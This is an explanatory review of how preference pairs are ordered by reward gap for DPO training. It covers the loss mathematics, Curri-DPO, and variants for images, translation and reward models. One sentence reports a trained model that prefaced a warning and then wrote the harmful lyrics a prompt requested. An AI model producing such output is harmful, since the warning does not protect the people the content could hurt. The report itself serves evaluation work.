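# Ordering Preference Pairs by Reward Gap and Difficulty: Easy-to-Hard Schedules and the Case for Dropping the Hardest Pairs

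## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what makes a pair easy or hard

Preference training comes late in building a chat model. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then usually train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After that, they give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

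Preference pairs differ in how clearly one answer is better than the other. In some, one answer is plainly right and the other useless, while in others the two are so close that careful readers might label them differently. Developers normally shuffle all the pairs together. Researchers are increasingly studying whether a model learns more when it trains on the clear pairs first. They disagree about whether to leave the close pairs to the end, drop them, give them a different loss, or train on little else.

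### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. If the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the responses are "About six minutes once the water boils, then cool it in cold water" and "Eggs are a good source of protein", the label is obvious. If the second response is instead "Six to seven minutes, then hold it under the tap", the label is close to a matter of taste.

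Much of this work sorts pairs using scores from a dataset named *UltraFeedback*. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one. The four were drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Scoring them together was meant to keep the standard consistent across responses. In a separate pass, GPT-4 critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score.

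The same response therefore has two kinds of rating, which are not quite interchangeable. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model (a model that predicts which response people will prefer) on the four-aspect scores, it matched human choices on one outside dataset 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% when they used the overall scores. On three other datasets, the difference was a percentage point or less.

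Pairwise training needs only two of the four responses, and most later work uses the reduction that the developers of the chat model Zephyr made. As *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a random draw from the other three supplies the rejected one. This "binarized" version has 61,100 training pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Because the random draw sometimes picks the worst of the four and sometimes the runner-up, the pairs include both wide score gaps and near ties.

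Other ways of building pairs change the mix of easy and hard pairs. In part of their experiments, Meng, Xia and Chen (*SimPO*, 2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This widens the gap within each pair, although five responses from one model may be similar to begin with.

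### The DPO loss

Most methods for learning from preference pairs start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when response 1's reward is higher by 2. If the model is right, the label on a pair with a tiny true difference could almost as easily have gone the other way, which is one reason to be suspicious of near ties.

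The older way to use these labels was to fit a separate reward model and then apply reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both steps. Their method, DPO, rests on a known result: for a given reward, the policy (the language model, seen as a source of responses) that best balances reward against the penalty is

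$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model or reference model (usually the SFT model), and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the chosen response $y_w$. What remains is the implicit reward margin. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let $g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the amount by which it has raised the log-probability of a response since the start. The margin is then

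$$m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]$$

and the DPO loss for one pair is simply $-\log\sigma(m)$.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, and after some training these become −112 and −127. The chosen response has gained 8 and the rejected one has lost 12, a difference of 20, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2. The rejected response's higher starting probability does not affect the margin, which measures only change from the reference model. A positive margin therefore does not guarantee that the chosen response is now more probable than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

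How strongly a pair moves the model depends on the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The term in brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
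|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In DPO, a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model, while a pair that it orders wrongly gets up to twice the starting weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate and produce bad text. DPO therefore already emphasizes the pairs that the model currently misorders, and any added schedule acts on top of that emphasis.

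At the first step, though, every pair has the same weight. The model in training is still an exact copy of the reference model, so every gain $g(y)$ and every margin is zero, and every weight is 0.5. The judge's scores only determine which response is labelled "chosen", so a lead of 0.25 points and a lead of 4 points enter the loss in the same way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among DPO's key limitations. The updates still differ from pair to pair because the bracket depends on the two texts. For example, if the responses share an opening, its contribution cancels exactly.

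### Two measures of difficulty

Researchers measure the difficulty of a preference pair in two ways. The first is the reward gap, the difference between the scores that an outside judge (a person, a language model or a reward model) gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Researchers can compute it before training, and it stays the same whichever model they train. The second is the implicit reward margin, the quantity $m$ above, which depends on the model being trained and changes during training. On either measure, a smaller value means a harder pair.

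A pair's reward gap does not always predict its margin. For example, a judge might score two answers to a medical question 4.75 and 2.0, where the rejected answer is fluent but wrong about a fact that the model never learned. The reward gap is wide, but the margin may stay near zero or go negative for a long time. In another pair, scored 4.25 and 4.0, only the chosen answer might have a bulleted list. If chosen answers in the dataset often have lists, the model may learn to favor lists early, and the margin then grows quickly despite the small reward gap.

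The score gap and the margin also differ at the bottom of the scale. In binarized UltraFeedback, the chosen response is by construction the one with the top score, so the score gap is never negative and the hardest pairs are ties. A margin can be strongly negative, so the pairs that are hard by margin include both those on which the model has no preference and those on which it strongly prefers the rejected response. The table shows very different weights for these two kinds of pair.

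LLM judges also have trouble with near ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two very similar answers, once in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. This figure does not carry over directly to UltraFeedback, whose judge scored responses instead of comparing them in pairs, but it gives some idea of how much label noise to expect when the gap is small.

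The margin is also zero for every pair at the start, so nobody can rank pairs by it without training a model first. One can compute it from the model during the run or use separate scoring models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, train their scoring models on half of the data and measure the loss on the other half, the "validation loss". (They call these models "reference models", which is not what the term means in the DPO loss.) Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a finished model that has already been through preference training, together with its checkpoint from before that stage. The model they then train may be a different one, in which case the margin still follows DPO's formula but measures how hard the pair was for the scoring model.

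### Easy first, hard first, or at the learner's pace

The idea of ordering lessons by difficulty is much older than language models. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when dogs learned a visual discrimination task. In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which defines a curriculum as a sequence of reweighted versions of the training data. Each example has a weight between 0 and 1 that can't decrease from one stage to the next. The variety of the data (its entropy) must increase at each stage, and at the end every example has full weight.

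A strict reading of that definition excludes many methods now called curricula. A method that permanently removes the hardest pairs is filtering, because those pairs never reach full weight. A single pass through a sorted list, which researchers still call a curriculum, does not qualify either, because the easy pairs drop out of training once the model has gone past them.

In the best-known experiment of the 2009 paper, a small neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Some runs began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The best results came from networks that trained on these special cases for half of the 256 allowed passes before switching to the full range. Bengio and colleagues had tuned the settings for the runs without a curriculum, which makes the comparison fairly strict. A network trained on both sets mixed together still did clearly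 worse than those trained with the best curriculum. They suggest that the easy examples may guide training toward a better region of the space of possible solutions, much as solving a smoothed version of a problem first can help with the rough one, or that the learner may waste less time on noisy examples it is not ready for.

A smaller experiment in the same paper, which did not involve ordering, bears on the second explanation. Bengio and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 50 points, then again on only those points that lay on the correct side of the ideal boundary. Leaving out the noisy points on the wrong side reduced average error from 17.1% to 16.3%.

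All of this requires someone to decide in advance which examples are easy. Kumar, Packer and Koller objected in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010) that a ranking by difficulty is often unavailable, and that what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. They instead select examples by their current loss, training in each round only on those whose loss is below a threshold $1/K$. The program then divides $K$ by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30% and admits harder examples, and repeats until all the data is included. In their experiments, the first round already included more than half of the data.

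The zero margins also cause a problem when the scheme is applied to DPO. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so any threshold initially admits either all the pairs or none. Kumar and colleagues' own models also needed a warm start, so they ran two ordinary rounds on all the data before selecting examples.

The reverse order, hardest first, is called anti-curriculum. The argument for it is that difficult examples may carry more information, since a learner gains little from examples it already handles. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) describe all these schedules using three components: a scoring function that gives each example a difficulty, a pacing function that sets how much of the data is available at each step, and an order, which can be ascending, descending or random. These components are a useful checklist for reading the papers on preference pairs, because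 not all of them specify all three. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes work on curricula for often leaving unclear how it scores difficulty and how often it recomputes the schedule.

### The tests

The experiments repeatedly use three benchmarks, all judged by a language model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own to produce a win rate. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, with 500 demanding prompts from real users and answers from an older GPT-4 as the baseline. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing them with another model's.

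Raw win rates on AlpacaEval favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, and it narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. MT-Bench separates models poorly. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 leading models and could confidently tell apart 87.4% of the possible pairings on Arena-Hard but only 22.6% on MT-Bench, so a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench deserves little weight. All three benchmarks remain in use, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores on each, using an open Llama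 model as the judge for some of them.

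## The case for showing large-gap pairs first

The DPO loss ignores the size of the reward gap, but a developer can still use the gap to order the training pairs. Several groups have proposed starting with the widest gaps and finishing with the narrowest.

Two ideas support showing large-gap pairs first. When one response is much better than the other, the pair gives the model a clear signal about what to make more probable. Fine distinctions may also be easier to learn after coarse ones. For example, if a model still answers a question about how long to boil an egg with a fact about protein, a comparison between two correct cooking times is of little use in training it.

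### Clear signals and coarse distinctions

Part of the case for showing large-gap pairs first is that their labels are less likely to be wrong. A judge whose scores are off by a point or two can reverse a narrow pair but not a wide one. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) tests this with three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, in which the chosen response led by at least 3 points, by exactly 2, or by exactly 1. On SysBench, a test of whether models obey standing instructions, the resulting models satisfied 83.2%, 82.9% and 80.9% of the constraints. The widest gap had almost no advantage over the middle one there, but it led by 1 to 1.5 points on a second test, Multi-IF.

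*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) adds a mathematical argument, concluding from a theorem it derives that large-margin pairs make DPO converge faster. The advice comes with the condition that the model's own probabilities should also differ widely between the two responses, in the same direction as the rewards, which a judge's scores cannot guarantee. A pair with a fluent but wrong medical answer could fail this condition even if the judge scored that answer far below the correct one. Faster convergence also doesn't guarantee a better final model.

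*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the second idea, coarse before fine, in a two-stage schedule for reasoning problems. In the first stage, every pair compares the best strategy for a problem with one of the alternatives. In the second, the two responses mostly share a strategy and differ in how well they carry it out. The paper argues for separating the stages because arbitrary comparisons between strategies use part of the training to rank bad options against each other.

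*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) starts training language-model agents on only short action sequences with a large reward difference, arguing that hard examples can make training unstable if they are introduced before the model has basic skills. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) makes much the same argument for image generators.

This reasoning relies on an analogy with how people learn, but an easy-to-hard order may help DPO less than it helps a student. If the clear pairs are quick to learn, DPO's own weighting will shift emphasis toward the harder pairs during a shuffled run, without any schedule.

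### Curri-DPO, step by step

Later work on language models often starts from Curri-DPO, a method introduced in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024). It was built around datasets with four rated responses per prompt. Ordinary DPO uses only one pair from the four. Pattnaik and colleagues thought that the model could also train on the other pairs, and that it would gain more from them in a deliberate order.

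They first rank the four responses from R1, the best, to R4, the worst. They then form three pairs, (R1,R4), (R1,R3) and (R1,R2), always with R1 as the chosen response. The model trains for one round on the (R1,R4) pairs from all the prompts, then one on the (R1,R3) pairs, then one on the (R1,R2) pairs. After each round, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

Suppose a judge rates four responses to one prompt 9, 7.5, 6 and 3. The schedule is then:

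| Round | Chosen | Rejected | Reward gap | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 (9) | R4 (3) | 6 | SFT model |
| 2 | R1 (9) | R3 (6) | 3 | Model after round 1 |
| 3 | R1 (9) | R2 (7.5) | 1.5 | Model after round 2 |

Changing the reference model each round resets every pair's weight to 0.5, so each round begins with full-strength updates, even on pairs that the model has partly learned to separate. Suppose round 1 raised the log-probability of R1 by 8 and, because R3 shares some of R4's faults, lowered that of R3 by 4. Measured against the SFT model with $\beta = 0.1$, the pair (R1,R3) would enter round 2 with a margin of $0.1 \times (8 + 4) = 1.2$ and a weight of only 0.23. Measured against the model from round 1, its margin is zero and its weight is back to 0.5. Changing the reference model also lets the model move further from the SFT model in total, since DPO's penalty now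 holds it near a model that has already moved.

Curri-DPO ranks each pair only against other pairs from the same prompt. If a second prompt has responses rated 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, its gaps are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so its "easy" pair in round 1 has the same gap as the first prompt's "hard" pair in round 3. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) object in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that Curri-DPO doesn't make difficulty comparable across prompts and that the pairs within a round come in random order. For any one prompt, the gap shrinks or stays level from round to round, but each round mixes wide and narrow gaps.

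### Three ways to score the responses

Pattnaik and colleagues tried three sources for the scores. For UltraFeedback they used GPT-4's overall score for each response. For OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, they used the human ratings.

The third source needs no judge to set the order, although a judge or a person still has to decide which response is R1. It uses the log-probability of each response under the reference model and orders the three pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected. The intuition given in *Curry-DPO*, the first version of the paper, is that a model can more easily tell responses apart if it gives them very different probabilities. The first round might therefore include (R1,R3) for one prompt and (R1,R4) for another.

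Unlike the implicit reward margin, this log-probability difference can rank pairs before any training. But a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have much lower values than short ones, and a large difference may reflect length more than quality.

In the full method with an updated reference model, ordering pairs by the judges' ratings mostly worked better than ordering them by log-probability. With Zephyr-7B, the GPT-4 ordering scored 7.43 on MT-Bench and the log-probability ordering scored 7.01. With Mistral-7B, the human ordering scored 5.71 and the log-probability ordering scored 5.54. The judges' ratings also gave higher win rates with one exception, where the difference was about one point on an 80-question test.

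### Results on 7B models

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts drawn at random from UltraFeedback and a version of Zephyr-7B that had been through SFT but not DPO. With 32 pairs per update, one pass over 5,000 pairs takes only about 156 updates. Pattnaik and colleagues also tried 10,000 prompts and saw little change.

GPT-4 judged all the main tests, which were MT-Bench, Vicuna bench (80 single-turn questions), the WizardLM test set (218 questions), and 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. On all but MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared each answer with the SFT model's answer, and a tie counted as half a win.

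| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.28 | – | – | – |
| DPO on (R1,R4) | 7.08 | 93.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| DPO on (R1,R3) | 7.14 | 88.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| DPO on (R1,R2) | 6.84 | 88.1% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Curri-DPO, GPT-4 scores | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Curri-DPO leads on three of the four tests. Its abstract lists 90.7% as the highest win rate on Vicuna, but plain DPO on the (R1,R4) pairs reached 93.2%. That difference is only two wins on 80 questions, so neither method has a meaningful lead. Curri-DPO's gains over the best single-pair run, 3.7 points on WizardLM and 5 on UltraFeedback, are more substantial.

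The win rate near 90% is measured against the model's own starting point, which makes it less impressive. GPT-4's preference for long answers may also have inflated it. The judging prompt told GPT-4 to ignore length, but the win rates lack a statistical correction for length like the one Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval.

Pattnaik and colleagues also tested the released Zephyr-7B chat model, whose developers had run DPO on one pair from each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. It scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and had win rates of 85.6%, 79.7% and 80.3% on the other three tests. Curri-DPO did better on all four with fewer than a quarter as many pairs. Plain DPO on 5,000 (R1,R4) pairs also beat the released model on the three win rates, so not all of Curri-DPO's advantage comes from training in stages. The choice of pairs seems to account for a good deal of it.

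For Mistral-7B trained on OpenAssistant, the two versions of the paper report different baseline scores. Both give Curri-DPO 70.9% on Vicuna and 81.8% on WizardLM. The published table gives the (R1,R4) baseline 74.3% on Vicuna and 69.5% on WizardLM, while the earlier table swaps these two figures. Both abstracts report gains of up to 7.5%, which matches only the earlier table. The average over the two tests is the same either way, about 76% for Curri-DPO and 72% for the baseline, but it is unclear whether Curri-DPO was slightly better or slightly worse than plain DPO on Vicuna.

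These figures date from 2024 and come from models that are small by today's standards. The comparison is also uneven, because Curri-DPO trained on three pairs per prompt and the single-pair runs trained on one. Pattnaik and colleagues also ran shuffled and fixed-reference versions, which are relevant to how much of the gain comes from the order.

### What each gap teaches on its own

The single-pair runs are informative even without a schedule because they all use R1 as the chosen response and change only the rejected one. Differences between the runs therefore show the effect of gap size when the quality of the chosen response is fixed.

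Training on the pairs with the narrowest gap gave the worst results on every test with both models. With Mistral-7B, the (R1,R2) run scored about 9 to 11 points lower than the (R1,R4) run on each win rate. This fits the claim that models learn little from near ties, or learn the wrong thing when the label is effectively random.

The two wider gaps are much harder to separate. Pattnaik and colleagues write that (R1,R4) gave the highest performance, but with Zephyr-7B, (R1,R3) scored 7.14 on MT-Bench against 7.08 for (R1,R4), and the two tied on the UltraFeedback prompts. With Mistral-7B, (R1,R3) was ahead on three tests out of four. Most of these leads are tiny. The MT-Bench scores had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, and MT-Bench separates models poorly. The results do support a threshold below which the gap is too small and above which widening it gains little.

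A larger experiment the following year found a similar pattern. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and scored them with a reward model. They kept seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean score, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of pair, for a total of 84 trained models.

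Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.63% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs whose chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean reward and whose rejected response was one above. Moving only the rejected response, to two standard deviations below the mean, raised the win rate to 48.18%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points lower than that.

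The training losses may explain this. The loss stalled on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in telling the responses apart. The loss fell lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, but the resulting model was not the best, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. Possibly, the worst of 200 responses is often obviously bad, such as one that breaks off or repeats itself, and the model can learn to avoid those flaws without learning much about good answers. The worst of four responses is usually less extreme, which may be why (R1,R4) worked better in Curri-DPO.

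*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls the belief that larger gaps improve DPO conventional wisdom, and argues that the quality of the chosen response limits what the model can learn. Some contrast is necessary, but once there is enough, making the rejected response worse helps little. On this view, wide gaps look useful in many datasets mainly because they tend to come with good chosen responses. That can't explain the weak (R1,R2) runs, which used the same chosen response as the others, but it does fit the near tie between (R1,R3) and (R1,R4).

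### After each round, and with all six pairs

Curri-DPO ends with the (R1,R2) pairs, which gave a poor result on their own. If they make the worst training set, the last round might be wasted or even harmful. Pattnaik and colleagues tested the model after every round, both for this schedule and for a longer one that used all six possible pairs from four responses, ordered by gap.

| After round | Three pairs: MT-Bench | Three pairs: UltraFeedback | Six pairs: MT-Bench | Six pairs: UltraFeedback |
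|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.06 | 77.2% | 6.96 | 82.1% |
| 2 | 7.14 | 86.4% | 7.26 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 7.43 | 87.9% | 6.98 | 84.2% |
| 4 | – | – | 7.46 | 87.6% |
| 5 | – | – | 7.41 | 85.0% |
| 6 | – | – | 7.32 | 85.8% |

In the three-pair schedule, the round on the hardest pairs added 0.29 on MT-Bench and 1.5 points on UltraFeedback. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that fine distinctions become useful after coarse ones, but it is not conclusive, since another round on easier pairs might have helped as much.

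Round 1, in the first row, won 77.2% on UltraFeedback, while the single-pair baseline won 82.9%, even though both trained on the same (R1,R4) pairs. The two runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how many times they went through the data.

The six-pair schedule took twice as many rounds and ended slightly lower, after peaking in round 4. In the example with ratings of 9, 7.5, 6 and 3, the three additional pairs are (R2,R4), (R3,R4) and (R2,R3), with gaps of 4.5, 3 and 1.5. Training on (R3,R4) makes a response rated 6 more probable, even though the dataset contains one rated 9. If the quality of the chosen response matters as much as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues, these pairs could limit the model's performance no matter how well they are ordered.

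*Curry-DPO* tried a lower-compute variant that kept only three of the six pairs, those with the largest log-probability differences. This variant did well on OpenAssistant, scoring 5.70 on MT-Bench, but worse on UltraFeedback.

### A 13B model and safety prompts

Pattnaik and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Tulu-13B, which is nearly twice the size of the other models. Curri-DPO beat plain DPO trained on (R1,R4) by 80.6% to 75.6% on Vicuna and by 76.1% to 71.7% on WizardLM. The two were effectively tied on MT-Bench, at 7.05 and 7.00, and the lead on the UltraFeedback prompts was only 1.3 points. The method still helped at 13B, but less consistently than with Zephyr-7B.

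They also tested the Zephyr-7B models on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Curri-DPO had a win rate of 69.0% and plain DPO 59.4%. In one published example, however, the Curri-DPO model began with a warning and then wrote the harmful song lyrics the prompt asked for. When sorting user messages by safety level, plain DPO had an accuracy of 52.9% and Curri-DPO 65.5%. On classifying toxic comments, the two models and the SFT model all scored between 54% and 56%.

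Kumar, Smith and Yadav tested the staged method more recently on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been removed. Their dataset pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, so they could not rank four responses as Curri-DPO does. Before training, they ask the model for its own answer, turn all three texts into numerical vectors, and measure which response the answer is closer to. A pair is easy if the answer is closer to the safe response. This method puts all the pairs on a single scale, which they had criticized Curri-DPO's ranking for failing to do.

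They divided the pairs into three groups by this measure and trained on them in three rounds, updating the reference model between rounds as Curri-DPO does. With the same number of updates, the staged method gave fewer harmful responses than plain DPO in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, lowering the average rate from 23.5% to 19.1%. On Qwen3-8B, two of the three improvements were under 1.5 points, well within the variation between training runs. Their own extension, which also orders the pairs within each round, reduced the average to 9.9%.

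These results extend the evidence for staged training to newer models and a different goal. They support sorting by reward gap only indirectly, because difficulty here means how far the model's own answer is from the safe response. A pair with an obviously harmful rejected response would have a large reward gap under any judge, but it still counts as hard if the untrained model would have written something similar.

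## The same ordering in images, translation and reward models

Curri-DPO needs several rated answers to each prompt, which many kinds of preference data don't have. A hotel manager, for example, writes only one reply to a review, while an image generator can make hundreds of pictures for one prompt. Researchers who wanted to order pairs from easy to hard in these settings had to find other ways to decide which pairs are easy.

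*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru et al., 2024) applies the same ordering to image generators. Its method, Curriculum-DPO, is separate from Curri-DPO despite the similar name. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) applies the ordering to translation, *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) to training reward models, and *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) to replies to hotel reviews.

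All four methods start with pairs whose two members differ a lot and move toward pairs that differ little. They vary in how they measure the difference, whether they return to the easy pairs later, and whether they train on the hardest pairs.

### Finding the easy pairs

Curriculum-DPO comes closest to sorting by reward gap. In their main experiments, Croitoru and colleagues generated 500 images for each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Any two images with different scores can form a pair, and the pair is easy if the images are far apart in the ranking. The 500 images for one prompt give up to 124,750 pairs, compared with six from four rated answers.

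The published algorithm divides the possible rank differences into five bands of equal width. With 500 images, the easiest band contains the 5,050 pairs that are 400 to 499 places apart, and the hardest contains the 44,550 pairs that are 1 to 99 places apart. In their experiments, though, Croitoru and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in score instead of rank, to avoid problems with unevenly spread scores.

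The DPO loss also needs a change for images, because diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing random noise step by step, don't provide a convenient log-probability for the finished picture. An earlier adaptation, Diffusion-DPO, uses prediction errors instead. It adds noise to both images in a pair, has the model predict that noise, and compares the model's errors with those of the frozen reference model. The loss is lower when the model improves on the reference more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

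Sorting by reward gap assumes that pairs with a wide gap are easy. Lin and colleagues checked this on pairs of summaries where people had rated their confidence in their choice from 1 to 9. On low-confidence pairs, the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B agreed with the human label less often, and a separate 70B reward model gave the two summaries closer scores. The reward gap tracks human confidence fairly well, at least for summaries.

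Scoring every pair with such a large model takes a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues build pairs whose rough difficulty they know in advance. Suppose a user complains about a neighbor who plays loud music all night. For an easy pair, they instruct a model to give a good answer and then a bad one, which might produce sympathy and an insult. For a hard pair, the model answers twice without special instructions, probably giving two polite replies. LLaMA-3.3-70B then picks the better one. Intermediate or "bridging" pairs combine an uninstructed answer with a deliberately bad or deliberately good one.

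Only the hard pairs need a judge, because the instructions determine the labels on the rest. These labels can be wrong if the model follows its instructions poorly. GPT-4o disagreed with the assumed order in 11% to 15% of the bridging pairs from Gemma-1-2B, 4% to 9% of those from LLaMA-3-8B, and 1% to 3% of those from Qwen2.5-32B. The approach is therefore more reliable with larger models.

*Curriculum-DPO++*, by the same group as Curriculum-DPO, includes a similar option for images. The preferred image always comes from the full prompt. For the rejected image, the program blanks out part of the prompt's numerical representation, starting at 90% and ending at 10%. The rejected image is usually easy to identify at first, but by the end it may be almost as good as the preferred one.

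For translation, Dragomir and colleagues order pairs by how similar the chosen and rejected translations are, starting with the least similar. They measure similarity by putting three standard scores on a common scale and averaging them. BLEU counts shared word sequences, METEOR matches individual words more flexibly, and COMET uses a neural network.

Two translations can have similar wording and still have a large reward gap. "The clinic is open on Sunday" and "The clinic is not open on Sunday" share most of their words, so BLEU would treat the pair as fairly hard. Any competent judge would see a large difference in quality, because one of them would send a patient to a closed clinic. Conversely, two good translations with different wording could look easy despite being nearly tied.

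The hotel study has just one human reply per review. Wang and Ge use it as the chosen response and have GPT-4 write a deliberately unsuitable alternative. If a guest complains mostly about slow or inflexible procedures, for example, the alternative offers more emotion than explanation. They define the contrastive distance of a pair as

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, and they train on pairs from the largest value to the smallest. This resembles the log-probability ordering that Pattnaik and colleagues tried, but the formula subtracts raw probabilities, which are tiny for a whole reply. Log-probabilities of −120 and −115 correspond to about $10^{-52}$ and $10^{-50}$, so the difference is almost entirely the second number. Taken literally, the formula would place pairs of long replies near zero however much their contents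 differ.

Wang and Ge fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B-Chat on 1,200 reviews and their replies. Their full method beat the best baseline by 17.0% on an automatic measure and had a 71.8% win rate with human judges. Besides ordering the preference pairs, the method constructs them, adds missing facts to the prompts and loosens DPO's constraint, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the ordering.

### Whether the easy pairs come back

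Curriculum-DPO keeps its easy pairs in the training pool, whereas Curri-DPO does not return to the (R1,R4) pairs after the first round. Curriculum-DPO trains for 400 steps on the easiest band, adds the next band, trains for another 400 steps on random draws from both, and so on. The pool is complete after 1,600 steps, and the model trains on it for the remaining 8,400.

Curriculum-DPO is therefore ordinary shuffled training for 84% of the run. If the schedule helps, its short opening phase must prepare the model to learn better from the full pool. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why curricula help, and the growing pool nearly meets their strict definition of a curriculum.

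CLewR returns to the easy pairs at the start of every epoch (a full pass through the data). Dragomir and colleagues were concerned about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned early as it trains on later examples. They sort the pairs once and use the same order in every epoch, so over three epochs the model moves from easy to hard three times.

Every epoch, including the last, still ends with the hardest pairs, so the model finishes training almost a full epoch after it last saw the easiest pairs. The restart can reduce forgetting compared with a one-way schedule, but it has no obvious advantage over shuffling in this respect, because shuffled training also repeats every pair once per epoch. Dragomir and colleagues compare the quality of the final translations, which does not directly test whether the model still ranks the easy pairs correctly.

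Lin and colleagues use four stages, each with a quarter of the prompts. The reward model trains first on the easy pairs, then on uninstructed answers against bad ones, then on good answers against uninstructed ones, and finally on the hard pairs. They found that the reward gaps in neighboring stages overlap considerably, and they suggest that this variety may help the model generalize. If so, the mixture of wide and narrow gaps in each round of Curri-DPO may be less of a flaw than Kumar, Smith and Yadav argued.

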